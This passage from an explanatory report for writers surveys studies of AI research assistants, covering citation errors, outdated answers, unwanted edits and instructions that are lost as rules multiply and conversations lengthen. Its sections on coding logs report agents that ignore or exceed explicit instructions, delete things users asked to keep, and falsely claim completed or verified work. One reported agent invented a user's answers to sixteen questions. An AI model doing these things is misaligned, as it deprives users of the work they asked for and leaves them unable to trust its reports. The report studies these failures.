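Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average error rate in the study, 30.2%. No model without search averaged below 53.8%. These averages combine rates per claim with rates per whole answer, and they include programming results, which are of little use to a nonfiction writer. Without the programming results, search reduced GPT-5.2's average from 60.9% to 45.7% and Opus 4.5's from 71.5% to 30.6%.

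Search helped most with research and medicine. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming. Both drops are small enough to be chance, so search made no clear difference there.

For the research questions, *HalluHard* also separates two kinds of failure. In a reference failure, the citation itself is bad, for instance because the work doesn't exist. In a content-grounding failure, the source does not support the claim. The two overlap, since a work that doesn't exist can't support anything. If every reference failure also counts towards the overall rate, subtracting it leaves the claims that had a sound reference but lacked support:

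| Share of claims about research questions (%) | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reference | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Sound reference, unsupported claim | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |
| No failure found | 24.7 | 47.4 | 16.0 | 70.4 |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references for both models. But GPT-5.2 was almost as likely as before to cite a real work for a claim the work didn't support. With search on, these claims accounted for 46.2 of the 52.6 percentage points in its failure rate, or 88%. Checking only whether GPT-5.2's references existed would have caught about one failure in eight.

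Opus 4.5 made this kind of error half as often as the other model. The researchers think the gap probably comes from the models' choice of sources, since an assistant can open an encyclopedia page more easily than a PDF of a paper. If so, Opus 4.5's error rate is lower partly because it cited sources that are easier to open. The benchmark measures whether a source supports the claim, but an author writing about a clinical trial would usually want to cite the trial itself.

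More careful reasoning had mixed effects. On legal cases, without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, but at high effort its answers were fuller, with 1,073 different references compared with 734 at low effort. The number of claims the judge could sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454. At nearly the same failure rate, that means more failed claims:

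1,184 × 0.462 ≈ 547
1,454 × 0.448 ≈ 651

A longer answer that seems better researched can leave an editor with more errors to correct, even when the model is no less accurate per claim.

Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. In the subjects that required citations, failure rates tended to rise in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. A model's input includes the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, so a writer has no more reason to trust a source because it appears in two answers from the same conversation.

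*HalluHard* also includes a separate test of 350 short questions about invented works and obscure real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often when the work was invented and were more likely to guess when it was real, perhaps because they had seen traces of the real works in training. This fits Anthropic's finding that a half-familiar name can keep a model from declining to answer, and suggests that search matters most for real but little-known subjects.

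All these rates come from difficult questions and models released in 2025. They are too high to use as estimates for everyday requests, and newer models may do better. The rates also depend on what the judge can read. The researchers left out Gemini with search because the judge could not open the links it returned, and paywalled sources may cause similar trouble for any model.

Google's own test of factual accuracy also showed that search tools help. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's model came first, which is a reason for caution about the ranking, although Google kept some questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. A possible bias towards one company's model matters less when comparing answers with and without search.

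### Old information and missing exceptions

The answers to questions about public life often change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test chatbots regularly, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is its first report on the results. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day, then graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some of these questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

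The fact-checkers assessed whether each model's answers were accurate, open about their sources and uncertainty, up to date, materially the same across different days and wordings, and balanced on democratically important questions.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. An earlier trial might have suggested worse results. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, models made dozens of major errors when the charity asked them to assess false claims earlier in 2026. The two exercises set different tasks, so the difference in results doesn't show that the models improved.

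Most of the faults Full Fact did find were errors of time and scope. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or did not account for changes to a policy or figure. An assistant can make this mistake by answering from its training without searching, or by searching and accurately reporting a page from last year. In the second case, the citation supports the answer, and only the date on the page shows the problem.

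Several models also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. To take an example that is not from the report, most working-age adults in England pay for prescriptions, but prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An assistant that finds an authoritative, current page about England could still wrongly write that "patients in the UK pay for prescriptions". Liu and colleagues call this kind of error an over-generalisation.

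Full Fact also found that models varied in how clearly they credited claims to sources and, in a few cases, gave inconsistent answers. One model abandoned a coherent answer. A colleague who asks the same question the next day may get a different answer, so a writer needs to keep the sources as well as the answer.

### How often people misstate their sources

Authors misrepresented their sources long before AI research assistants existed. Medical researchers study this as "quotation accuracy", which means whether a cited work supports the author's statement, with or without quotation marks. According to Liu and colleagues, a systematic review of such studies that Jergas published in 2015 estimated that 25.4% of citations in the medical literature contained an error of this kind. The estimates for major and minor errors were 11.9% and 11.5%.

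Error rates varied widely between studies. Among those Liu and colleagues cite, Lawson and Fosker found errors in 6.7% of citations, while Davids and colleagues and Goldberg and colleagues both found rates above 80%. Journals surely differ in quality, but a spread that wide suggests the researchers also differed in what they counted as an error, so the pooled figure of about a quarter is a rough guide at best.

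That quarter and the 30.6% of claims that failed when Opus 4.5 used search measure different things, so they don't show that the assistant was nearly as accurate as medical authors. The benchmark's questions were deliberately hard, so the assistant's failure rate was higher than it would be on a typical paragraph. The automated judge may also have failed some sound claims because it couldn't find or open the evidence.

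Other differences favour the assistant, which could satisfy the benchmark with an encyclopedia page, while the medical articles had to cite specialist literature. The errors may also differ in severity. The medical review separated major errors from minor ones, but the assistant's single failure rate doesn't show how many of its errors would mislead a reader about something important.

Authors had also revised the medical articles, and editors and often reviewers had read them before publication, while the assistant's answers were first attempts. An author who checks the assistant's draft might bring its error rate well below 30.6%, or might add new errors in revision. To find out whether assistants make published work more or less accurate, researchers would have to give comparable assignments to authors with and without an assistant, and have the same people check both sets of finished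 articles against their sources.

The human figures do show that a source cited in a respectable journal may not support the claim. This matters for assistants too, because they read those journals. If a review article wrongly reports that the Lyon study found cooling at night, an assistant that takes the statement and its citation from the review without opening the study can copy both perfectly and still pass on the mistake.

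## The kinds of ignored instruction that users report

An assistant can describe its sources accurately and still not do what the user asked. Users complain about this in interviews, in blog posts, and especially in their conversations with the assistant. The most detailed evidence comes from programmers, because some publish full records of their sessions with coding agents, assistants that can edit files and run commands. Programmers and writers give different instructions, but both often want one part of a long text changed and the rest left as it is.

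The complaints fall into seven kinds. The examples in the table are invented, and a single reply can belong in more than one row.

| Kind | What the writer asks | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Uses memory instead of the supplied sources | "Use only these four reports." | Adds a death toll that none of them gives |
| Fills a gap | "If a report has no date, write 'not found'." | Supplies a likely date |
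| Changes protected text | "Leave the quotations alone." | Corrects the grammar in one |
| Drops a rule of length, format or style | "No more than 300 words, in British spelling." | Writes 450 words about a "harbor" |
| Does more than the writer asked | "Is this paragraph clear?" | Rewrites the paragraph |
| Repeats a corrected fault | "She was an engineer, not an architect." | Calls her an architect again two replies later |
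| Reports a check that it did not do | "Check the page numbers against the PDFs." | Says they are all correct without opening the PDFs |

### What the coding logs contain

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed almost half because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

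The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%, misreported the state of its own work in 22.6%, and went beyond the request in 10.2%. An episode could have several labels. Most of the other episodes involved faulty code or a wrong diagnosis of a technical problem.

Some agents refused to use an available language model that the developer had asked for, because their knowledge of which models existed was outdated. A research assistant would make a similar mistake if it "corrected" a recent figure in a supplied report to an older one from its training.

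Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) describes an agent that invented a user's answers. The user had started a planning procedure in which the agent was to ask questions and save the answers in a file for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice as the user's, and it then presented a summary of the decisions. The user asked where the answers had come from. An assistant summarising a set of interviews could similarly invent the contents of a recording that failed to transcribe. Earn Honest Dollar's test with web pages showed that an explicit warning reduces such inventions but doesn't end them.

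Some users report that agents make changes they didn't ask for or had ruled out. One developer asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in a single database column, and the agent produced a full migration procedure. Other agents deleted things the developer had asked them to keep, or treated a question about the code as permission to change it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that responded to harmless requests by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user had never mentioned. Writers have the same problem on a smaller scale when they ask whether a paragraph is clear and get a new paragraph.

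In ordinary chat, models may be increasingly likely to do more than the user wants. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) tested newer models on 2,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The original replies delivered more than the user wanted in 17.2% of cases, compared with 27.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most other faults became less common, and the newer models failed much less often overall.

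**Length, format and style.** *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 16,000 sessions that included programming, writing and information retrieval. A search of users' messages for words that signal a correction found them in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. About 7,000 corrections concerned lost context, 2,100 a wrong approach and 1,900 the format. Only 714 were classed as "instruction ignored" and 316 as hallucination.

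That makes ignored instructions about 6% of the total, far below the 38.3% that Tang and colleagues report for broken constraints. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the studies classify errors. If a user asks for a table and the agent writes a list, one study can count it as a format error and the other as a broken constraint. Keywords are also a crude way to identify what went wrong.

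Some developers told their agents to mark a task as done only after explicit approval, but the agents kept marking tasks as done without it, even after repeated objections. A session was also more likely to contain a problem if the previous session on the same project had one (51.9%, compared with 33.6% otherwise). This doesn't prove that agents fail to learn from correction, because some projects are harder than others.

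Chatbot users have the same problem. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines a pattern in which the user keeps correcting the model and it keeps producing much the same output. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that assistants forgot the original goal of a conversation. When corrections failed, several started again or tried another model. Emsley also had to ask repeatedly for a complete reference list.

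### Work reported as done

False reports of completed work matter especially to authors, who may ask an assistant to check a draft and then not check it themselves. In the coding logs, agents said that uploads or tests had succeeded, but the next turn showed that they hadn't. In 27.6% of the false reports, the agent had also broken a constraint, typically by claiming to have met a condition that it hadn't.

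Transluce's researchers examined 8,600 sessions for what they call overselling. An agent oversells when it has the information to report accurately, but its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better verified than the record supports. An LLM judge applied this definition, and a second model argued against each verdict the judge marked as severe. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or the misconduct was flagrant, such as inventing the results of a check. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case.

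In a milder example, closer to what an author is likely to see, a user reported that a link was missing from a web page. The agent fixed the problem and listed the link under "Verified working", although it could not view the page, which was behind a login. It had good reason to think the link was there, and it had properly tested other items on the list. An assistant that has read only the abstracts of ten papers could similarly write "all citations verified".

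The figures of 22.6% and 1.8% are compatible because they count different things. Tang and colleagues' percentage is a share of complaints. Converted to a frequency, it is

16,118 × 0.226 / 20,574 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 false reports for every 100 sessions, with some sessions containing several. Transluce's figure is the share of sessions with at least one severe case. It also includes cases that the user never noticed, which the other study leaves out.

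Heavy users describe the problem as worse than either figure suggests. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a safety researcher reports first-hand that AI agents often oversold their work. The researcher adds that the tasks were unusually hard to check and that the agents often ran unsupervised for long periods, which probably made the problem more common and more visible. A book-length research project may share some of those conditions.

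### Why complaints do not give a rate

Users don't complain about most failures. Potts and Sudhof had a language model label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of the conversations had only one user message, which left no room for an objection, but even in longer conversations half of the failures drew no visible reaction. These labels depend on a model's judgement of what the user wanted.

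Users who don't complain may still be dissatisfied. Inexperienced participants in *Feedback by Design* often gave up on an assistant because they didn't know they could correct it. A writer may also notice an unwanted change and undo it by hand, which leaves no complaint in the log.

Frequent complaints don't always mean that the work failed. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or objected to its output on 50.2% of prompts. Yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of all the sessions in their collection a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Many users correct details until they are happy with the result.

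A problem can make up a larger share of complaints in one setting even though it happens less often there. Broken constraints made up 49.5% of the episodes in sessions run from a command line and 32.3% of those inside a code editor. But problems of all kinds were less frequent on the command line, at 0.051 per turn compared with 0.132 in the editor. Multiplying the shares by these rates gives roughly 2.5 broken constraints per 100 turns on the command line and 4.3 in the editor. Similarly, broken constraints and false reports grew as a share of all problems between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of problems per turn fell, so the larger share does not by itself show that either became more frequent.

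The log studies also overlap, because Tang's team, Lv's team and Transluce all used sessions from SWE-chat, whose contributors are programmers who chose to publish their work. Similar findings from the three therefore confirm each other less than they seem to, and none of the three studies sampled authors.

Accounts from publishing are fewer and less detailed. In October 2026 Wired interviewed bestselling authors anonymously about their publishers' use of AI. According to the A.V. Club's *Read This*, one author found invented quotations from their novel in marketing copy, and others complained of revisions that did not entirely make sense. The accounts show that such errors can damage an author's trust in a publisher. But they don't include the instructions the publishers' staff gave the software, so the fault could lie in the request, the model or the lack of a check afterwards.

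### Vague and conflicting instructions

Some complaints are about instructions that the user never clearly gave. If a writer asks for a "tighter" chapter, the assistant may cut examples that the writer wanted to keep. Lv and colleagues found that users typically add requirements as they see results, and that sessions with more than one message had a median of ten. A later message that looks like a correction may therefore be a new request.

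Tang and colleagues tested this explanation by labelling the cause of each episode. They attributed 15.4% to vague or inconsistent instructions and 36.5% to the agent's failure to follow a clear one. For 26.9%, the log did not show the cause. If all of these came from vague instructions, vagueness would account for about 42% of episodes, more than the share attributed to ignoring clear instructions. The labels are also uncertain. Two human experts gave the same cause in only 65% of a sample, and the language model that labelled the full set matched their agreed answer in 72%.

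The result is firmer for particular kinds of complaint. When the agent broke an explicit constraint, the researchers attributed the problem to a failure to follow a clear instruction in 73.7% of cases. When it misread the developer's intention, they attributed the problem to a vague request in 44.1% of cases. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that loaded more content as the user scrolled. Directly inconsistent instructions were so rare, at 0.11%, that the researchers merged them with the vague ones.

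The cases above divide in much the same way. The user could not have turned the sixteen empty replies into real answers by rewording the request, and the instruction "mark this done only after I approve it" is hard to misunderstand. But in the Ars Technica case, if Edwards asked ChatGPT only why the other tool had refused the blog post, ChatGPT broke no instruction by paraphrasing the post.

An assistant could often resolve the doubt by asking, but in Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Asking can also help when instructions for nonfiction conflict. For example, if an author asks for a 300-word summary that keeps every quotation, and the quotations alone come to 280 words, the assistant should point this out before cutting anything.

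### Measuring unwanted changes

Complaints can't show how much an assistant alters without the user noticing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this directly with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, fiction and computer code, and edits that a second instruction can reverse.

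Suppose a historian asks a model to split a timeline of 40 events into separate lists by country and then, in a new session, to merge the lists back into one timeline in date order. A perfect model would return the original. If one event is missing and another is now dated 1913 instead of 1931, 38 of the 40 events are intact, and a simple count gives a score of 95%. Nobody has to write a reference answer, because the original timeline serves as one.

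The benchmark's own scoring is more careful. Software for each field breaks a document into its parts and compares their meaning. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. A model that ignored both instructions would score 100%, so the researchers checked that the models had attempted the edits.

They chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and tested 19 models. The table shows the average percentage of the original content that survived for the three best models and one older one. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

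| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Models did best on Python code, where 17 of the 19 kept at least 98% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for an author to spot.

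The average hides how uneven the damage was. Large losses accounted for 86% of everything Opus 4.6 lost, and half of its runs had none. On a rough calculation, the runs that did have a large loss gave up

26.9 × 0.86 / 0.497 ≈ 47

points each in such failures. An author who compares one revised chapter with the original and finds it intact therefore has little assurance about the next.

The researchers gave four OpenAI models tools to read and write files and run code, so that they could change a few lines without reproducing the whole document. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average. They often wrote out whole files anyway, and using the tools gave them more text to process. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, and a better editing program might do more to protect the untouched text.

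The test strains a model more than a single copy-edit does. Many of the edits reorganise an entire document, which the researchers found harder than local changes to wording. The model also receives unrelated files alongside the document, and nobody corrects errors between edits. Without the unrelated files, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. The figures after two edits are a better guide to a short job, though even those cover a full reorganisation and its reversal. The 20-edit figures better reflect the experience of an author who repeatedly sends the same chapter for revision without comparing versions.

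Newer models probably do better. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between versions it released 16 months apart, and all three leading companies have since replaced the models tested. Document length may matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) after 20 edits, but only 59.9% of those ten times as long.

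## Why instructions are lost as they multiply and conversations lengthen

Many complaints in the coding logs each concerned a single clear rule, but writers often give an assistant several rules and expect it to follow them for the rest of the conversation. With so many rules, the assistant may break one in its first reply, or it may follow them all at first and stop later. Researchers have measured both problems, and the evidence about the number of rules is stronger than the evidence about conversation length.

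### The arithmetic of several rules

Suppose an assistant keeps each rule with probability q, and breaking one rule makes it no more likely to break another. The chance that it keeps all n rules is then

q^n

If an assistant keeps each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps all of ten rules in 60% of replies, so a writer would find at least one broken in about two replies out of five. With twenty rules, it keeps them all in 36% of replies. To follow every rule in a twelve-rule style sheet in nine replies out of ten, it would have to keep each rule about 99.1% of the time.

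The formula assumes that failures are independent and that q stays the same however many rules there are. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested both assumptions by giving 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve rules, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden word or sentences that grow steadily longer. Software checked every rule, so the results don't depend on an LLM judge.

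Failures to follow different rules were nearly independent of each other. The average for a pair of rules was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the two always fail together). The exceptions were mostly rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes six sentences instead of five breaks both a rule that asks for five sentences and a rule that their first letters spell "DREAM".

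But q did not stay the same. The table shows the percentage of individual rules that four of the models kept.

| | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 |

The formula predicts, based on GPT-5.5's score with one rule, that the model would follow all seven rules about 89% of the time. It did so less than half the time, even though it was the best model in the study. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

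Some of these failures came from the set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva let it write longer outputs, because it had been using up its output allowance on reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused to attempt about half of the tasks they failed. The rules were also stranger than those of most writers, and the required word counts were only 40 to 60.

Even with the right value of q for each number of rules, multiplying averages underestimates how often models keep every rule. With eight rules, the 15 models kept 40.7% of individual rules on average, and 0.407^8 is less than 0.1%, yet they kept all eight 5.7% of the time. The average hides large differences between models and between tasks. If one model keeps 90% of its rules and another 10%, their average is 50%, and 0.5^8 is 0.4%. But the better model would keep all eight 43% of the time and the worse one almost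 never, so their average success rate would be about 22%.

### Which rules fail first

The kind of rule matters as much as the number of rules. In Vasileva's tests, models obeyed a ban on a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time across all the tests. For a rule requiring an exact number of sentences, the figures were 100% and 54%. A model can obey the ban by avoiding one word, but it has to keep track of the whole answer to get the sentence count right. An older test of GPT-4o, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), found a similar contrast with only one rule at a time. The model always obeyed a ban on commas but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time.

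*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) included instructions closer to what a writer might give, such as keeping to a tone, an audience or a scope. The researchers gave 14 models 1,471 tasks with a median of six such requirements, and three LLM judges graded the answers. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the weakest model met every requirement in 53.0% of tasks and the strongest in 76.5%.

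Another part of the benchmark gave models one to three rules about form, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Models followed all the rules in 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The rate at which they followed each rule hardly changed, which seems to conflict with Vasileva's finding that it falls. However, the researchers had kept only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight attempts. Difficult combinations of three rules were less likely to pass that filter, which may have hidden a fall.

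Letting Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, reason before it answered raised its success rate on the rules about form from 22.3% to 37.6%.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) presents IFScale, a benchmark that uses much longer lists of one simple kind of rule. Twenty models each had to write a business report containing particular words, and the list grew from 10 words to 500. Even the best model included only 68% of the 500.

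The share of words included fell as the list grew, so q was not constant. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly, while others declined steadily. Most errors were omissions. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models were noticeably more likely to miss words near the end than near the beginning.

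Newer models have done far better on this test. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated it in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, 2026). Three of the original models did about as badly as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists much longer. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words on a list of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half on a list of 2,000.

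The same model, GPT-5.5, kept only 53% of twelve rules in Vasileva's study. A required word can go almost anywhere in a long report, and including it rarely makes another word harder to include. But rules about sentence length, paragraph count and banned letters all restrict the same short text. The keyword test therefore doesn't show that an assistant will follow a long style sheet, a limitation Arize partly acknowledges.

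### Conversations of fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following rules throughout a long conversation. The researchers simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which users with different jobs and interests asked everyday questions. The rules came from real chats and included "Don't use any pronouns" and "Answer in at most 100 words". The researchers left out rules that models usually follow without being told. A reply passed only if it followed every rule in force at that point.

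The study tested eleven models, ten of them open-weight and many of them small. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| How the user gave the rules | Average fall | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start and two more later | 63% | 40% |
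| A changing mixture | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates how much the models forgot. At the first turn they had one rule to keep and at the last they had three, so accuracy would have fallen even if they had followed each rule as reliably as before. The judge adds to the effect. When the researchers tested it on answers that did obey a rule, it wrongly rejected 11.5% and gave no usable verdict on another 0.2%. If those errors are independent, a perfect model would score about 88% with one rule and

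0.883^3 ≈ 69%

with three.

Still, adding rules gradually seems to do some harm of its own. When the user added a rule every five turns, all three rules were in force by turn 11. From then on, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

LLM judges can also be too lenient. Kutomanov cites a test with ten rules in which an LLM judge passed 65.7% of the answers and a program passed 21.3%.

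When users replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. It then tended to fall faster than before. This shows that models can follow a newly stated rule after dozens of turns, but not that repeating an old rule works equally well. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test of repeating rules in conversations of up to 20 turns about images. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share of rules that models followed by 22.3 percentage points on average.

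Models' rule-following declines much less in shorter conversations. *ComplexIF* found no effect of length between four and ten turns, and models kept rules from the opening message as often as those from the latest one. However, in *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) found that the share of rules kept fell from 88.7% to 65.3% within eight turns. They measured this drop in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and users added and changed rules during the conversation.

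### Rules that a model can restate but doesn't follow

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user stated one lasting rule, asked several related questions without mentioning it again, and then asked a question to which the rule applied. A reply had to both follow the rule and answer the question.

Across seven models, the average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling from 64% to 54%. A smaller test took three of the models further, using 40 conversations at each of the later lengths:

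| Success rate (%) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At turn 12 | 96.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| At turn 20 | 92.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 |
| At turn 30 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| At turn 50 | 82.5 | 32.5 | 95.0 |

GPT-5.4's decline is less certain than it looks. In another of the study's tests, which used twelve rules about numbers, format or logic, the model scored 91.7% at turn 12, 100% at turn 30 and 91.7% at turn 50. Each length had only twelve conversations, so one failure changes the score by more than eight points. The study's tables are also inconsistent for GPT-5.4-mini, whose overall score is 98.4% even though its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89%.

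The researchers also checked whether a model that broke a rule had lost track of it. They copied the conversation up to that point and, in the copy, asked the model to list its instructions. In 70 of 79 failures (88.6%), it stated the rule correctly. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, left out the bracketed word count required at the end of every reply, but described the requirement accurately when asked.

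Gemini accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but the share was similar without it (27 of 32). The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In a further check of ten conversations per model, Gemini never restated the rule and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only once, although Claude often followed it. The wording of the question or a tendency not to reveal instructions may therefore affect the result.

Other work supports the general finding. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes DriftBench, a benchmark in which models accurately restated rules they were breaking. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama 3.1 8B to list the rules in force before each reply. On familiar kinds of rule, its list was right in 92% of turns. But it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as it had before the training.

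None of these studies covers the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. Scores on the keyword test rose quickly, so the newer models probably follow more instructions, but how much they have improved in long conversations is unknown.

### Proposed causes

**Distant text carries less weight.** As a model chooses each token, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the tokens before it, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were spread evenly, a 300-token style sheet would receive 10% of the total in a 3,000-token conversation and 0.5% in a 60,000-token one. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives this dilution mathematically and reports an experiment that supports it as a cause of models drifting from their instructions. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that, in part of LLaMA2-7B, the weight on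 the opening instructions dropped sharply between turns.

The dilution is well supported, but its effect on behaviour is less clear. The 2026 paper warns that attention weights are an unreliable guide to how information flows, because some tokens attract a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. Models in *ComplexIF* also kept recent rules no more often than early ones, which suggests that distance isn't the main problem. However, ten turns may be too few for the effect to show.

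**Software cuts or summarises old messages.** A conversation can outgrow the context window, or the assistant's software may shorten it to save money. A rule that is no longer in the input can't influence the reply. In *SEQUOR*, the software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation became too long for a model, which may explain some of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because average accuracy still fell by 27% in the changing mixture of rules, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

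A summary could lose an instruction in a less obvious way, for example by recording that the user wants "formal British prose" but leaving out the ban on semicolons. The tests described here didn't cover summaries, so there is no figure for how often this happens.

**Training favours short exchanges.** A model trained mostly on single questions and answers may get little practice in applying a rule many turns later. The best evidence comes from *DIAL* (2026), which describes a method of adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction. When the researchers trained it only on single replies, its score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. When they added earlier conversation to half of the training examples, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. A related method with the same added training still lost the instruction from the second turn onward if the user gave it only once. Training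 on longer conversations can therefore help, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem in commercial assistants comes from a lack of such training.

**Habits of style override unusual requests.** Zhu and Yuan describe telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write as a formal Victorian correspondent, without contractions or modern slang. It did so for several turns, then answered an emotional message with "That's a great point!" Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to answer only in numbered lists of three items, added an unnumbered caveat. Both models returned to the way assistants usually write, which suggests that their usual style overrode the instruction.

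A few examples can't establish the cause, though the idea would also explain why models can state a rule they are breaking. The assistant's own replies may make the problem worse. They soon take up far more of the conversation than the user's instructions do, and one reply in the wrong style becomes an example for the next. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a rule that every reply should begin with the letter r. The model followed the rule in the first turn but had stopped by the fourth, after producing thousands of tokens of its own text. This single case doesn't separate the effect of those replies from the effect of distance from the rule.

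**Instructions conflict.** A writer's request is rarely the only instruction the assistant receives. The company that runs the assistant, known as the operator, usually adds its own, and an uploaded document may contain others. An operator might ask for brief answers with bullet points while the writer asks for continuous prose. If the assistant follows the operator's instructions and the writer can't see them, it will seem to have ignored a clear request.

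There is little direct evidence of how often this happens to writers, though openly inconsistent instructions were very rare in Tang and colleagues' coding logs. Vasileva paired contradictory rules to see what models do when they can't obey both. All 15 models showed the same preferences. For example, when one rule banned digits and another required them, the models usually obeyed the ban. Those conflicts were all within a single user's request, so the results don't show whose instructions the models would follow if the operator and the writer disagreed.

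These causes can act together, and the tests rarely separate them. The evidence is strongest for the number of rules, which causes many failures even in a first reply, when no instruction is far back in the conversation or has been cut from it.

### A twelve-rule style sheet over thirty turns

The biographer of Ruth Calder, the fictional bridge engineer, might draft a chapter with an assistant over thirty turns, giving it twelve rules in the opening message. Twelve is realistic, since the instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark based on real AI agents, average 11.9 constraints.

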